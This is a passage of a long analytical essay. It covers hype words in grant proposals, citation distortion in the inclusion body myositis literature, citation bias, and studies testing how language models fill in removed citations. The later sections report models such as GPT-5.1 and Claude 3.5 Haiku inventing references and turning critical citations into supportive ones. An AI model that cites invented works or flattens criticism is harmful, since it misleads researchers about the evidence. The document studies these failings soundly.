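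According to Kellogg Insight, proposals with 2% promotional words were 54% more innovative than the average proposal. That figure compares their predicted score of 12.3 with the median score of 7.99. But the predicted score for a proposal with the usual 1% was 11.0, probably because a few very high scores pull the predictions up. Doubling the share of promotional words from 1% to 2% was therefore associated with a score only about 12% higher. Scores also varied so much that the share of promotional words is a poor predictor of any one proposal's score. The score measures how unusual the reference list is, and an unusual list doesn't guarantee a good idea.

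Peng and colleagues also found that the innovativeness score did not predict funding. If promotional words worked by drawing attention to new ideas, one might expect proposals with newer ideas to do better. Uzzi could reply that reviewers are wary of unusual proposals and that hype partly offsets this wariness. In that case, hype should help innovative work more than conventional work.

There is some evidence of this in journal papers. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* had published with their peer reviews. They divided the papers into thirds using a similar measure of novelty. In the most novel third, papers with more promotional words in the introduction received more favourable comments on their novelty. There was no significant relationship in the other two thirds.

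The effect was weak. The analysis explained only about 1% of the variation in reviewers' comments, even though it included the number of authors, the field and the year. Promotional words also had almost no correlation with novelty (0.023, where 1 is perfect). The journal had accepted all these papers, so the link could be stronger or weaker among rejected ones. Yang and Zhang's estimates for less novel papers are zero or slightly positive, although they conclude that excessive promotion "backfires" there.

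*Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. An extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two words per abstract, was associated with 14% more citations a year, and with 9% more after the researchers adjusted for field, year and other features. Here too, authors with important results have more reason to use promotional words, which could explain part of the association.

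### Taking the words out and putting them in

To get closer to causal evidence, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in grant proposals with neutral synonyms. They scored the tone of each version with SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific papers, after training it further on about 1,000 sentences that three people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. Replacing all the promotional words made the tone less positive in more than 88% of the proposals to the National Science Foundation and more than 92% of those to the NIH.

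This shows, unsurprisingly, that SciBERT had learned to treat "revolutionary" as more positive than "different". Some replacements also changed the meaning, because a "different innovation" may not be revolutionary. The experiment is evidence that a model can recognize the tone of these words after training on examples labelled by people. It doesn't show that the words persuade anyone, because no reviewer read the altered proposals.

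Millar and Budgell have studied how promotional language affects human readers. *Impact of hype on clinicians' evaluation of trials* (2023) reported a pilot study that hinted at an effect on clinicians but was too small to establish one. *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature* describes a larger, though still small, randomized trial that began in April 2024. Millar and Budgell chose four abstracts without hype from leading journals on spinal care and made a version of each with six promotional phrases, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". Chiropractic students rated the abstracts on a 10-point scale for rigour, novelty, the researchers' competence and how likely they themselves were to apply the findings.

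By January 2025, 36 students had finished. The estimated effect of hype was 0.067 points, which was not statistically significant. No final results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

The interim report gives no confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the data rule out an effect as large as the 0.71 points that spin added in Boutron's experiment with clinicians. The estimated effect for novelty was about half a point larger, but this difference was not significant either. But some of the added phrases, such as "This is the first study to" and "conducted by an experienced radiologist", also give information, so by the deletion test they are not pure hype. If even these phrases made little difference, praise alone probably has no large effect on such readers.

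The students were also judging finished studies. Grant reviewers choose among proposed studies, with less evidence to go on, and may be easier to sway. The trial therefore does not contradict the findings on grants. To settle this, researchers would have to give real reviewers the same proposals with and without the promotional words.

### Disagreements about what counts as hype

All the counts depend on people being able to tell hype from ordinary description. Absolutely Maybe, a blog hosted by the publisher PLOS, notes that research groups differ in what they count as hype, although those it discusses all found an increase. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) tested how well people agree about individual sentences, using 50 sentences from recent NIH grant abstracts for each of 11 novelty-related adjectives from the list.

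Three researchers labelled the 550 sentences using written guidelines. To count as hype, an adjective had to express a positive judgement. It also had to be exaggerated in itself, add little to the sentence, be strengthened by the author ("truly novel") or stand beside another promotional word ("innovative and creative"). In doubtful cases, the researchers considered the tone of the whole sentence.

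The three annotators disagreed on 119 sentences, and the kappas between pairs of them ranged from 0.60 to 0.78. After a discussion these rose to at least 0.94, and the researchers discarded 13 sentences that remained unsettled. The initial kappas are a better guide to how far independent readers agree, because the later ones mostly reflect the discussion. The initial agreement was only slightly better than the agreement between raters of spin.

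| Adjective | Sentences in which it was hype |
|---|---|
| groundbreaking, revolutionary, unparalleled, unprecedented | 200 of 200 |
| innovative | 41 of 50 |
| creative | 33 of 48 |
| unique | 33 of 48 |
| latest | 28 of 47 |
| emerging | 22 of 45 |
| novel | 18 of 49 |
| first | 17 of 50 |

The top row has a perfect score because the guidelines treat those four words as exaggerated almost by definition. The figure for "novel" matters more, because this word gained the most uses in both grants and papers. If it is hype as often in papers as in grants, only about 190 of its 524 additional uses per million were hype. Many of the rest may describe things that were new.

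Batalo and colleagues then tested language models on about 108 of the sentences. A fourth researcher, who had not seen the guidelines, agreed with the final labels 82% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini matched the labels 83% of the time with only a short definition of hype, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 model matched them 64% of the time. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 86% after training on the other sentences.

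These scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "hype" would have been right 73% of the time. According to the table, giving each adjective its most common label without reading the sentences would be right in 422 of all 537 cases, or 79%. BERT labelled only about four more sentences correctly than the human reader did.

A version of BERT pretrained on biomedical abstracts did slightly worse than the ordinary one (84%), so this comparison gives no sign that training on more papers helps a model recognize hype. It may even make hype harder to detect. Llama often labelled promotional sentences as neutral, and Batalo and colleagues suspect this is because promotional adjectives have become so common in scientific writing. They did not test this explanation, and GPT-4o mini did well even though it was presumably also trained on a great deal of scientific writing.

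### Hype since the arrival of chatbots

Millar's counts end in 2020, before authors had ChatGPT, so AI did not start the trend, though it may have accelerated it. In the 17 million papers that Cunningham and colleagues analysed, the use of hype rose faster from 2023, and computer science overtook business as the field that used it most.

To look for AI writing, they compiled the 300 words most over-represented in AI-written abstracts compared with human ones. The top ten include "delve", "meticulous" and "groundbreaking", and "groundbreaking" is also one of Millar's 139 hype words. This overlap may explain part of the 30% gap in hype between abstracts with strong and weak signs of AI writing. Removing the shared words would not entirely solve the problem, because an author who likes "meticulous" may well like "rigorous" too, even when writing without a chatbot.

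A simple check would be to repeat the comparison on papers from 2015. If abstracts rich in "AI words" already contained 30% more hype then, the gap would reflect a preference for certain words that predates chatbots. The faster rise in hype since 2023 is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the AI word list and Cunningham and colleagues found similar results with other lists of hype words. But the timing alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

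### What a model could learn from these words

A model trained on these texts would learn that "scalable" and "transformative" are associated with recent abstracts, and that "important" became rarer in grant applications but more common in papers. It could also pick up faint clues about an author's age and gender. Qiu and colleagues found that promotional words made up 1.2% of the text in applications from the youngest researchers and 0.8% in those from the oldest, and that men used slightly more of them than women.

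As hype becomes universal, its mere presence reveals less about the author. Suppose a model has to predict whether a grant abstract contains any of the 139 words, and knows only the proportion *p* of abstracts that do. Its average penalty is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This entropy fell from 0.59 nats in 1985, when *p* was 0.72, to 0.13 nats in 2020, when *p* was 0.97. Knowing about the author can lower the model's average loss on this question by at most that amount. Some information remains in the number and choice of words, which still vary, but an applicant who called a project "novel" in 2020 was mostly following common practice.

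A link between promotional language and reward is harder for a model to learn because the text usually doesn't include the reward. The NIH archive has no rejected applications, so a model trained on it could learn that funded researchers praise their work, but not whether they praise it more than rejected applicants do. Adding the rejected applications would help only if every application were labeled with the funding decision. Even then, the difference between 0.93% and 0.89% would be a weak signal in a few thousand documents.

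Papers contain a little more information about rewards. Their reference lists show which earlier papers scientists cited, so a model could in principle learn how the style of an abstract relates to how often the paper is later cited. But it would have to combine evidence from a great many documents, which predicting the next word seldom requires. Peer reviews are more direct evidence, because a reviewer who praises a paper's novelty or complains about its exaggerations is responding to a particular text.

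A language model can learn the link most easily by reading about it, because the abstracts of the studies by Peng, Qiu and Stavrova state that promotional language goes with more funding or more citations. Developers who trained a model only on scientific papers would still include these studies unless they removed research about researchers. The model could then recommend "groundbreaking" to an applicant without having learned any pattern from real applications. It would have no better evidence than Peng and colleagues that the word would sway a reviewer.

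## How citation built authority for a claim about a muscle disease

Authors can make a claim look well supported by choosing which earlier papers to cite. The best-documented case concerns inclusion body myositis, a disease that slowly weakens the muscles, and beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. By 2007 at least 200 journal articles had stated that muscle fibres in patients with this disease also produce beta amyloid, and many researchers thought that the protein injured the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced where this belief came from. He studied how other authors had supported the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true.

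### Papers, citations and paths

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for English-language papers that might discuss muscle disease together with beta amyloid, the larger protein that cells cut to make it, or the RNA that encodes the larger protein. He found 766, of which 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He copied every statement about the claim from those 242 papers, recorded which papers were cited for it, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the claim.

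The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. It contained 220,609 citation paths, or chains in which one paper cites a second, which may cite a third, and so on. Of these paths, 220,553 supported the claim and 28 were critical.

A small made-up network shows how a few hundred citations can produce so many paths. Suppose six papers discuss whether a certain protein occurs only in one muscle disease.

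| Paper | What its authors did | Papers they cited | Paths from it to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the protein in diseased muscle | None | – |
| B | Looked for it in more patients and found almost none | None | 0 |
| C | Found it in other muscle diseases too | None | 0 |
| D | Reviewed the field | A | 1 |
| E | Made mice that overproduce the protein | A, D | 2 |
| F | Reviewed the field again | A, D, E | 4 |

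The number of paths from a paper X to A is the sum of the numbers for the papers that X cites:

n(X) = Σ n(Y), with n(A) = 1

For F this gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the whole network has seven paths to A and none to B or C. Someone who starts at F and follows every reference will never find the contrary results. If a seventh team cites A, D, E and F, it adds 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 paths, which more than doubles the total, although A is still the only evidence for the claim.

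Early reviews strongly influence the outcome. If D had also cited B and C, four paths would have led to each of them: from D, from E through D, from F through D, and from F through E and D. Those two extra citations would have given the contrary findings eight paths in total, compared with A's seven.

In the real network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths increased 777-fold. The number of paths is therefore a poor measure of how strongly anyone believed the claim, but it helps identify the papers through which the belief spread.

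### Six papers that almost nobody cited

Greenberg compared ten papers that reported original data. Four supported the claim, and all four came from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. None of the four included a count of affected muscle fibres, and their methods could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the protein it is cut from.

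The other six contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more came from the laboratory behind the supportive papers. Its researchers had found the precursor protein and its RNA in regenerating muscle fibres in every other muscle disease they examined, so these molecules were not unique to inclusion body myositis.

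The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each. The six contrary papers received about two each. The laboratory behind the supportive papers also neglected its own two contrary papers, so hostility to rival laboratories cannot explain all of this. In one of the two, its researchers had reported that immune cells invading the muscle produce beta amyloid, and that this also happens in other inflammatory muscle diseases. They never cited these data again, although they cited other original data on beta amyloid 104 times.

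The omissions also affected which experiments looked worthwhile. In 17 papers, researchers described animals or cell cultures as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to the original data went to the four supportive papers. If the molecules also appear in other muscle diseases, a mouse that overproduces them may be no better a model of this disease than of the others.

Greenberg uses the term amplification for the growth of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. One review lay on 63% of all paths in the network, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four other papers picked at random. The reviews did not mention the data that contradicted the claim, and nobody published a rebuttal of those data.

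To test how much the omissions mattered, he scored each paper's authority with a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. All ten top-scoring papers in the real network supported the claim. He then simulated a network in which everyone who made the claim also cited comparable contrary work available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This shows that omission was enough to keep them obscure, but not that they deserved equal weight, because the simulation gave them the missing citations regardless of their quality.

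### Citations that do not match their sources

Sometimes authors did cite an inconvenient paper but changed its meaning, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. One team examined five patients and found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of them, and only "a few fibres" containing them in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirmation of the claim. Greenberg admits that readers could disagree about whether two weak positives out of five confirm anything. But some of the papers also cited the study for a build-up of the precursor in fibres with small cavities, when three of the patients had such fibres and no precursor in them. Over ten years these three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

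Other authors presented a guess as a fact. The guess was that beta amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle, which would make it a likelier cause. In one paper, researchers had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Others later cited that paper when they stated as fact that the deposits come before the cavities, though nobody had done a new experiment in between. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. He found the claim about timing in 27 papers, stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations. Nine of those citations were to papers that did not discuss timing.

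Seven papers also cited short conference abstracts as if they were full papers, 17 times in all. A reader would assume that a journal had published the methods and data after peer review.

### The claim in grant applications

Greenberg then used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 NIH-funded grant applications. The agency released nine, apparently those most relevant to the claim, and eight contained at least one of these distortions. Of 23 citations to the original data, 20 went to supportive papers, two misrepresented a contrary paper as supportive, and one acknowledged contrary content.

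In one application, the researchers wrote that the build-up was an early event in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation" of beta amyloid. They cited two papers. One proposed the idea only as a hypothesis, and the other called it likely, citing the first.

As with hype, successful applications alone can't show whether the distortions helped. But a reviewer who knew only the popular review articles would have had no reason to object, and the applicants may not have known better either. Greenberg suspects an information cascade, in which people see an advantage in accepting the prevailing view instead of relying on their own knowledge. Applicants need a strong hypothesis based on published work, so they gain by repeating an accepted one. He also points out that researchers who fail to find something seldom have much more to say about it, so contrary results can be forgotten without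 anyone suppressing them.

### How typical the case is

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Surgeons who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, but an article questioning whether it worked received only two citations.

But researchers choose such cases because something looks wrong, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), *Scientific citations favor positive results*, which covered 52 studies from many fields. Of these, 29 found citation bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. On average, papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them (confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8).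 Papers whose authors concluded that their hypothesis was right received 2.7 times as many as papers whose authors did not (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

In Greenberg's network, the average supportive paper received more than 20 times as many citations as the average contrary one. This is an extreme case, so we can't assume that most accepted medical claims rest on such lopsided citing.

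In *Citation bias* (2021), Gøtzsche notes that the meta-analysis left out his 1987 study, probably the first to show citation bias in medical trials, although three of the studies it included had cited his. He had compared the reference lists in 76 reports of trials of anti-inflammatory drugs with the earlier trials that each report could have cited. In 44 reports the list was more favourable to the new drug than the available evidence, in 22 it was less favourable, and in 10 it was neutral.

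Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust for the prestige of the journal. In one study of 458 articles, those with significant results had twice as many citations as the others, but the difference disappeared after this adjustment. Gøtzsche explains that the adjustment may remove a real effect. If significant results get into better-known journals, and scientists cite those journals more, then prestige is one way significant results attract citations.

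Citation can also seem biased toward unsupportive studies. Reviews of pneumonia vaccines cited unsupportive trials twice as often as supportive ones, but most of the unsupportive trials were newer, so the reviewers may simply have preferred recent work.

Later work by the Dutch team behind the meta-analysis, *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021), found citation bias in favour of positive results in four of six biomedical networks. In all six, authors were more likely to cite their own papers, papers by established scientists and papers in prominent journals. Gøtzsche remarks that the team's senior researcher co-authored 12 of the 39 works cited in that article.

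Evidence is mixed on whether scientists eventually correct such patterns. Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’* (2023) reports that researchers who studied psychology papers saw signs of self-correction. But Scientific American's *Why Bad Science Is Sometimes More Appealing Than Good Science* reports that in another study, papers that other researchers could not replicate had more citations than those they could.

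### Citations that editors demand

Authors sometimes add citations to satisfy an editor, whatever they think of the evidence. Journals gain prestige when papers cite them, so some editors press authors to cite the editor's own journal. Rice (2012) describes how the editor of the journal *Leukemia* told an author that only one of the paper's 42 references was to that journal and asked for more.

In 2012 Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong published a survey of researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. They counted a request as coercive if the editor asked only for citations to the editor's journal, without saying that the paper failed to credit earlier work or suggesting particular articles or authors. The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports that 40% of the 6,672 respondents knew of the practice, and half of those had experienced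 it. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Journal Editors Coerce Authors to Self-Cite* (2012), 86% thought the practice inappropriate, but 57% would go along with it. Junior academics were more likely to comply.

In the survey reported in HAI Controversies' *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012), respondents complained about 175 journals, one of them 49 times. Many independent complaints about one journal are hard to dismiss, but a single complaint is much weaker evidence, because respondents were recalling the previous five years and may have confused journals or misread a reasonable request. Researchers who had experienced coercion may also have been more willing to answer. Fong and Wilhite's *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (2017) extended the work to 18 disciplines, including medicine, but only about 10.5% of the people contacted responded.

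Nothing in Greenberg's study suggests that editors caused the pattern he found. Editors who coerced authors into citing their journal would increase its citations regardless of what its papers found, whereas the authors in his network favoured particular results.

### Debts and persuasion

The sociologist Robert Merton regarded citation mainly as scientists' way of acknowledging what they owe to each other's work. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and colleagues who use the findings give them recognition in return. Careers and funding depend on that recognition. References also let readers check the sources. Merton thought the strength of this obligation to give credit was clearest when somebody broke it, since scientists treat uncredited borrowing as theft. The long argument over how much credit Watson and Crick owed to King's College is based on a rule of this kind.

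In 1977 Nigel Gilbert, who later interviewed the biochemists with Mulkay, offered a different explanation. He argued that authors cite papers their readers already respect to persuade those readers that their own results are valid, new and important. In his view, authors also use these citations to signal which part of the research community they belong to, and they help establish which work counts as good.

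Studies of citing behaviour give each theory some support. *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric* cites Baldi, who concluded that there was little evidence for the persuasion theory. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated every reference in one of their own papers. They rated references for ideas and methods as more important than references for general background, which suggests that they could distinguish work they had relied on from work they had added for context. D'Ippoliti, however, found that economists were more likely to cite their co-authors, people who shared their research interests and people with similar political views. Political agreement does not create an intellectual debt, but economists who share political views may also find the same arguments more convincing.

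A single citation can both repay a debt and help persuade readers. The myositis researchers probably owed something to the supportive papers, and citing them also made their own projects look sensible. Most citations may well repay debts. But Merton's rule only requires authors to cite work they have used, so someone writing a review could credit every influence and still ignore every contrary finding. The wish to persuade explains such omissions better, though many happen because the author doesn't know about the contrary work.

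Authors who clearly know about a contrary result may still leave it out unintentionally. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls that in talks on the genetics of children's language problems, she regularly cited three twin studies that found a strong genetic influence. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth with very different results, although she knew it well and had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review, and thinks she had trouble remembering results that did not fit her view. The laboratory that never cited its own data on immune cells may have had a similar lapse, or may have left the data out deliberately.

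### What a model could learn from the citations

Apart from the grant applications, Greenberg worked from published text, and a language model could be trained on the same papers. It could learn to recognize when a hedge has been lost by comparing the sentence in the cited paper with the one that cites it. The text also contains clues to why authors cited something. In the survey of psychologists, a reference's location, frequency and length of discussion predicted how important the author considered it, though less well for self-citations.

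Omissions are much harder for a model to learn about. Detecting one requires knowing that a relevant paper existed when the authors wrote, and that they did not cite it. Next-word prediction does little to teach this, because the loss depends only on the words that authors wrote. If 94% of the citations to original data go to one side, a model lowers its loss by predicting that the next one will too. It would learn to reproduce the bias, and might repeat it when recommending references, without representing that any papers had been left out.

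Authors even more rarely explain in the text why they left a paper out. They may never have seen the contrary paper, or may have forgotten it, thought it badly done, reached a journal's limit on references or hoped that nobody would bring it up. The published sentence can be identical in every case. Coercion is equally hard to detect in print, because the extra references are published but the editor's email usually is not. Fong and Wilhite used surveys because, without asking authors, it is difficult to find out whether they padded their references.

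Authors reveal more when they mention contrary evidence and argue with it. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four psychology findings that later studies had strongly contradicted. Most papers that cited the original studies left out the contradictory ones. Of the papers that mentioned the contradictory studies and still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original. A model could learn from those defences how scientists justify keeping a belief, but the authors who said nothing may have had quite different reasons for keeping theirs.

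To test whether a model can infer why new papers left out particular studies, researchers could privately ask the authors and compare their answers with the model's explanations. Their answers would be an imperfect standard, because someone who forgot a study, as Bishop did, may invent a better reason when asked.

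## Language models filling in missing citations

Greenberg could show which papers authors had left out, but not what someone else would have cited at the same point. With a language model, a researcher can delete a citation from a finished paper, have the model fill the gap, and compare its choice with the author's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, did this on a large scale to test whether models support, contrast with and merely mention earlier work as often as human authors do.

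They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences of 2025 and found 63,944 sentences that cited 132,913 works in all. They removed one sentence at a time and gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, conference and year, and the number of works the removed sentence had cited. Each model had to write a new sentence, name the same number of real works, and label its own citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not remember the missing sentences.

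Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified the intent of the human sentences and the models' sentences separately, without seeing the titles of the cited works. "Contrasting" here covers findings that contradict the paper, competing methods, and older systems that a new one has to beat. Much of the contrast in these papers is ordinary competition between methods. In one example, the authors credit a family of rival methods with "greater efficiency" and point out its limits only in the next sentence.

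### A sentence about theory of mind

One of the papers describes a framework for AI agents that work with people in real time. Its related work section says that researchers have used theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, to improve reasoning in such settings. The missing sentence comes next, and after it the paper explains that its own framework combines theory of mind with a psychological theory of fast and slow thinking.

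The missing sentence cited a study showing that language models fail to apply theory of mind when they make decisions. GPT-5.1 instead wrote that recent work had shown theory-of-mind-like abilities emerging in large language models, and cited a 2023 paper by Kosinski. The judge labelled the original as contrasting and the replacement as supporting.

Both sentences are on the right topic, but the authors' sentence also creates what Swales called a gap by saying that current models fall short, so readers need the new framework. If models already have the ability, the next sentence loses much of its point. To get this right, GPT-5.1 needed to consider why the authors raised the subject just before presenting their own system. A human reader might have guessed wrong too, since the neighbouring sentences contain no "however" or similar signal. GPT-5.1 marked its answer as low confidence.

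### Less contrast and more support

The judge classified 19% of the human authors' citations as contrasting, 21% as supporting and 60% as mentioning. Only 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' citations were contrasting. Five of the six models had a higher share of supporting citations than the humans, with GPT-5.1 highest at 41%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about level with the humans at 20%.

| Source of the citations | Contrasting, according to the judge | Human contrasts that stayed contrasts | Supporting, according to the model itself | References found in a database |
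|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – | not asked | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 67% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% | 59% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 28% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 47% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 75% | 39% |

Where a human had contrasted, the models wrote a supporting sentence in 12.5 to 31.1% of cases. They made the opposite change in only 3.6 to 7.6%. This looks like an aversion to criticism, but some of the imbalance follows from the overall rates. If GPT-5.1 had ignored the context completely, it would have turned 41% of the human contrasts into support and kept 14%. It actually turned 29% into support and kept 45%. Its rate of contrast in all the other gaps, *q*, then follows from

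0.14 = 0.19 × 0.45 + 0.81 × *q*

which gives *q* ≈ 0.07. GPT-5.1 was therefore about six times as likely to contrast where a human had done so as elsewhere. It had a fair idea of where contrast belongs and still wrote too little of it.

No second human filled in the gaps, so it is hard to judge how poor a score of 45% is. A researcher who knew only the title and two neighbouring sentences would surely miss some of the contrasts too. But lack of context was not the main problem. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract for 600 gaps, it still wrote contrasting sentences for only about 11% of them, although a third had originally held one.

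The judge is another source of uncertainty. Three people labelled 90 of the human sentences, and the judge agreed with their majority on 73% (a kappa of 0.60), so it was about as reliable as the raters who code spin. The same people labelled GPT-5.1's replacements for 77 of these sentences. By their majority vote, supporting citations rose from 37% to 55% (about 28 sentences to 42), and contrasting ones fell from 26% to 18% (about 20 to 14). By the judge's labels, the contrasting share fell twice as far, from 35% to 19%. All three people found both changes, but their labels are clearly better evidence for the rise in support than for the fall in contrast, which amounts to about six sentences.

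All the papers also come from one field, where authors routinely compare new systems with older ones. Greenberg found hardly any critical citations in the myositis literature, so a model's citations there could not have shown much less contrast than the originals.

### Famous works and invented ones

The models also preferred famous works, choosing ones with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the humans' choices. The gap was widest for supporting citations. It was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two of the models chose slightly less cited works than the humans did. The main difference for contrasting citations was age, with the models choosing works that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Human authors tend to contrast their work with recent and relatively obscure competing works.

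These comparisons include only the references that Liu and colleagues could find in a bibliographic database. They checked 100 of the missing titles from each of two models. Of the 100 from GPT-5.1, 28 were invented, 51 were real works with garbled titles and 21 were real works the search had missed. Of the 100 from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were invented. If these samples are typical, GPT-5.1 invented about 8% of all its references and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 44%.

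Dropping the garbled references could exaggerate the preference for famous works, because models garble obscure ones more often. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer science papers, checked the details by hand, and found only 15 entirely correct. Among the papers that existed, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word once a paper had about 1,200 citations. But dropping references cannot explain the result for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the strongest preference for famous works of all six models, because Liu and colleagues found nearly as many of its references as they did of the human ones.

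The preference extends well beyond language processing. For *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked it for as many relevant references as the paper really had. They could find 43% of the roughly 274,000 references it suggested. Over 60% of those they found were among the 1% most cited works of their field and year, more than twice the share among the papers' real references.

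Famous works are easier to recall, so Algaba and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's findable suggestions with an equal number of the most cited works from each real reference list. The suggestions were still cited significantly more in most fields, but not in five, including medicine, which supplied a large share of the papers.

The invented references are informative because nobody has ever cited them, so fame cannot explain them. They matched the topics of the papers slightly better than the real works that GPT-4o suggested. They were also more recent than the references human authors had chosen, whereas GPT-4o's real suggestions included relatively few of the newest works. GPT-4o seems to have learned that scientists like to cite recent papers, but to have learned about too few recent papers to do so itself. Only 9% of its real suggestions appeared in the reference list of the paper in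 question, so it had not simply memorized those lists.

The same pattern may explain part of the age gap that Liu and colleagues found. If models mostly garble or invent their recent references, removing those leaves the older ones. When Liu and colleagues looked only at works from before 2024, which all the models could have known, the models still favoured older work more in contrasting citations than in the others, but the difference was only 0.4 to 1.0 years.

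### Whose colleagues?

Authors also cite people they know. To measure this, Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking any two who had published together between 2015 and 2024. Citing one's own work counts as a distance of 0, a co-author's work as 1, and a co-author's co-author's work as 2. For each citation, they averaged the distances between the first and last authors of the two papers. The mean was 3.40 for the human citations and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models' citations.

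The difference is clearest in citations of oneself or a direct co-author, which made up 7 to 10% of the human authors' citations and 0.5 to 1.6% of the models'. Among the human citations, they were more common in supporting citations (9.8%) than in contrasting ones (7.3%), while the models showed no such difference. The network could connect only about a quarter of the human citations, so these figures describe well-published researchers best. They also don't prove favouritism, because people who have worked together often use the same methods and have good reason to cite each other for them.

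The prompts that Liu and colleagues used allow a simpler explanation of the distances than their suggestion that models have learned less about authors' social networks. The template they print contains no author names. In the example about theory of mind, markers also replace the citations in the neighbouring sentences, so the prompt did not show GPT-5.1 whose work the authors had just discussed. Neither a model nor a human expert can favour the authors' colleagues if the prompt does not identify the authors. The distances show what happens when somebody uses a model in this way, and are hardly evidence that models absorb public fame from scientific papers but not private alliances.

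A stronger model might have worked out some of the names, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did from titles and abstracts in the tests by Desai and colleagues. The older models in this experiment were given only a title and a few sentences.

Algaba and colleagues did give GPT-4o the authors' names, and in every discipline it still suggested the authors' own work less often than the authors had cited it. Its rate of self-citation varied across disciplines much as theirs did. That might mean it had learned where self-citation is customary. It could equally reflect the size of specialties, since in a small one almost any relevant list will include some of the authors' own papers.

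This is better evidence that models neglect the authors' circle, but it has two weaknesses. Algaba and colleagues asked for relevant references, not for a prediction of what these authors had cited, so the task didn't particularly call for GPT-4o to use information about them. They also counted self-citations only among the suggested references that they could find. Most scientists' papers are not famous, so GPT-4o could easily have garbled a reference to one, and the count would have missed it. Counting how often the unfindable references carried the authors' own names would show whether GPT-4o was attempting self-citations that were missed.

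Invented references may preserve real partnerships between authors, though the evidence here is a single example. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, it made one up by four authors, two of whom, Chitturi and Raghunathan, are co-authors of a real study. Papers list their co-authors on the first page, so a model can learn which names go together if it sees them often enough. Niimi reports that GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors earliest, so it may know a paper before it knows all of its authors.

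Liu and colleagues gave no names when they asked for a prediction, and Algaba and colleagues, who did give names, didn't ask for a prediction. An experiment could do both, then swap in the names of another group from the same field. If the predicted citations shifted towards the second group's colleagues, that would show the model had learned something about who works with whom, because only the names in the prompt would have changed.

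Private disputes are even harder to study. The judge read only published sentences, so even the human-written contrasts show only disagreements scientists chose to print. A model that wrote every contrast correctly would have learned how scientists disagree in public, as Watson and Crick did with Pauling.

### Choosing from a list

Names can influence a model's choice of references when it does see them. The information scientist Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, gave four models the titles and abstracts of 660 papers, each with a list of works that the paper really cited. Every work on a list carried invented authors, either all with men's names or all with women's, and the models had to pick the ten most relevant. By rotating the names, the experiment presented the same works under both. The measure of bias was

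(*m* − *w*) / (*m* + *w*)

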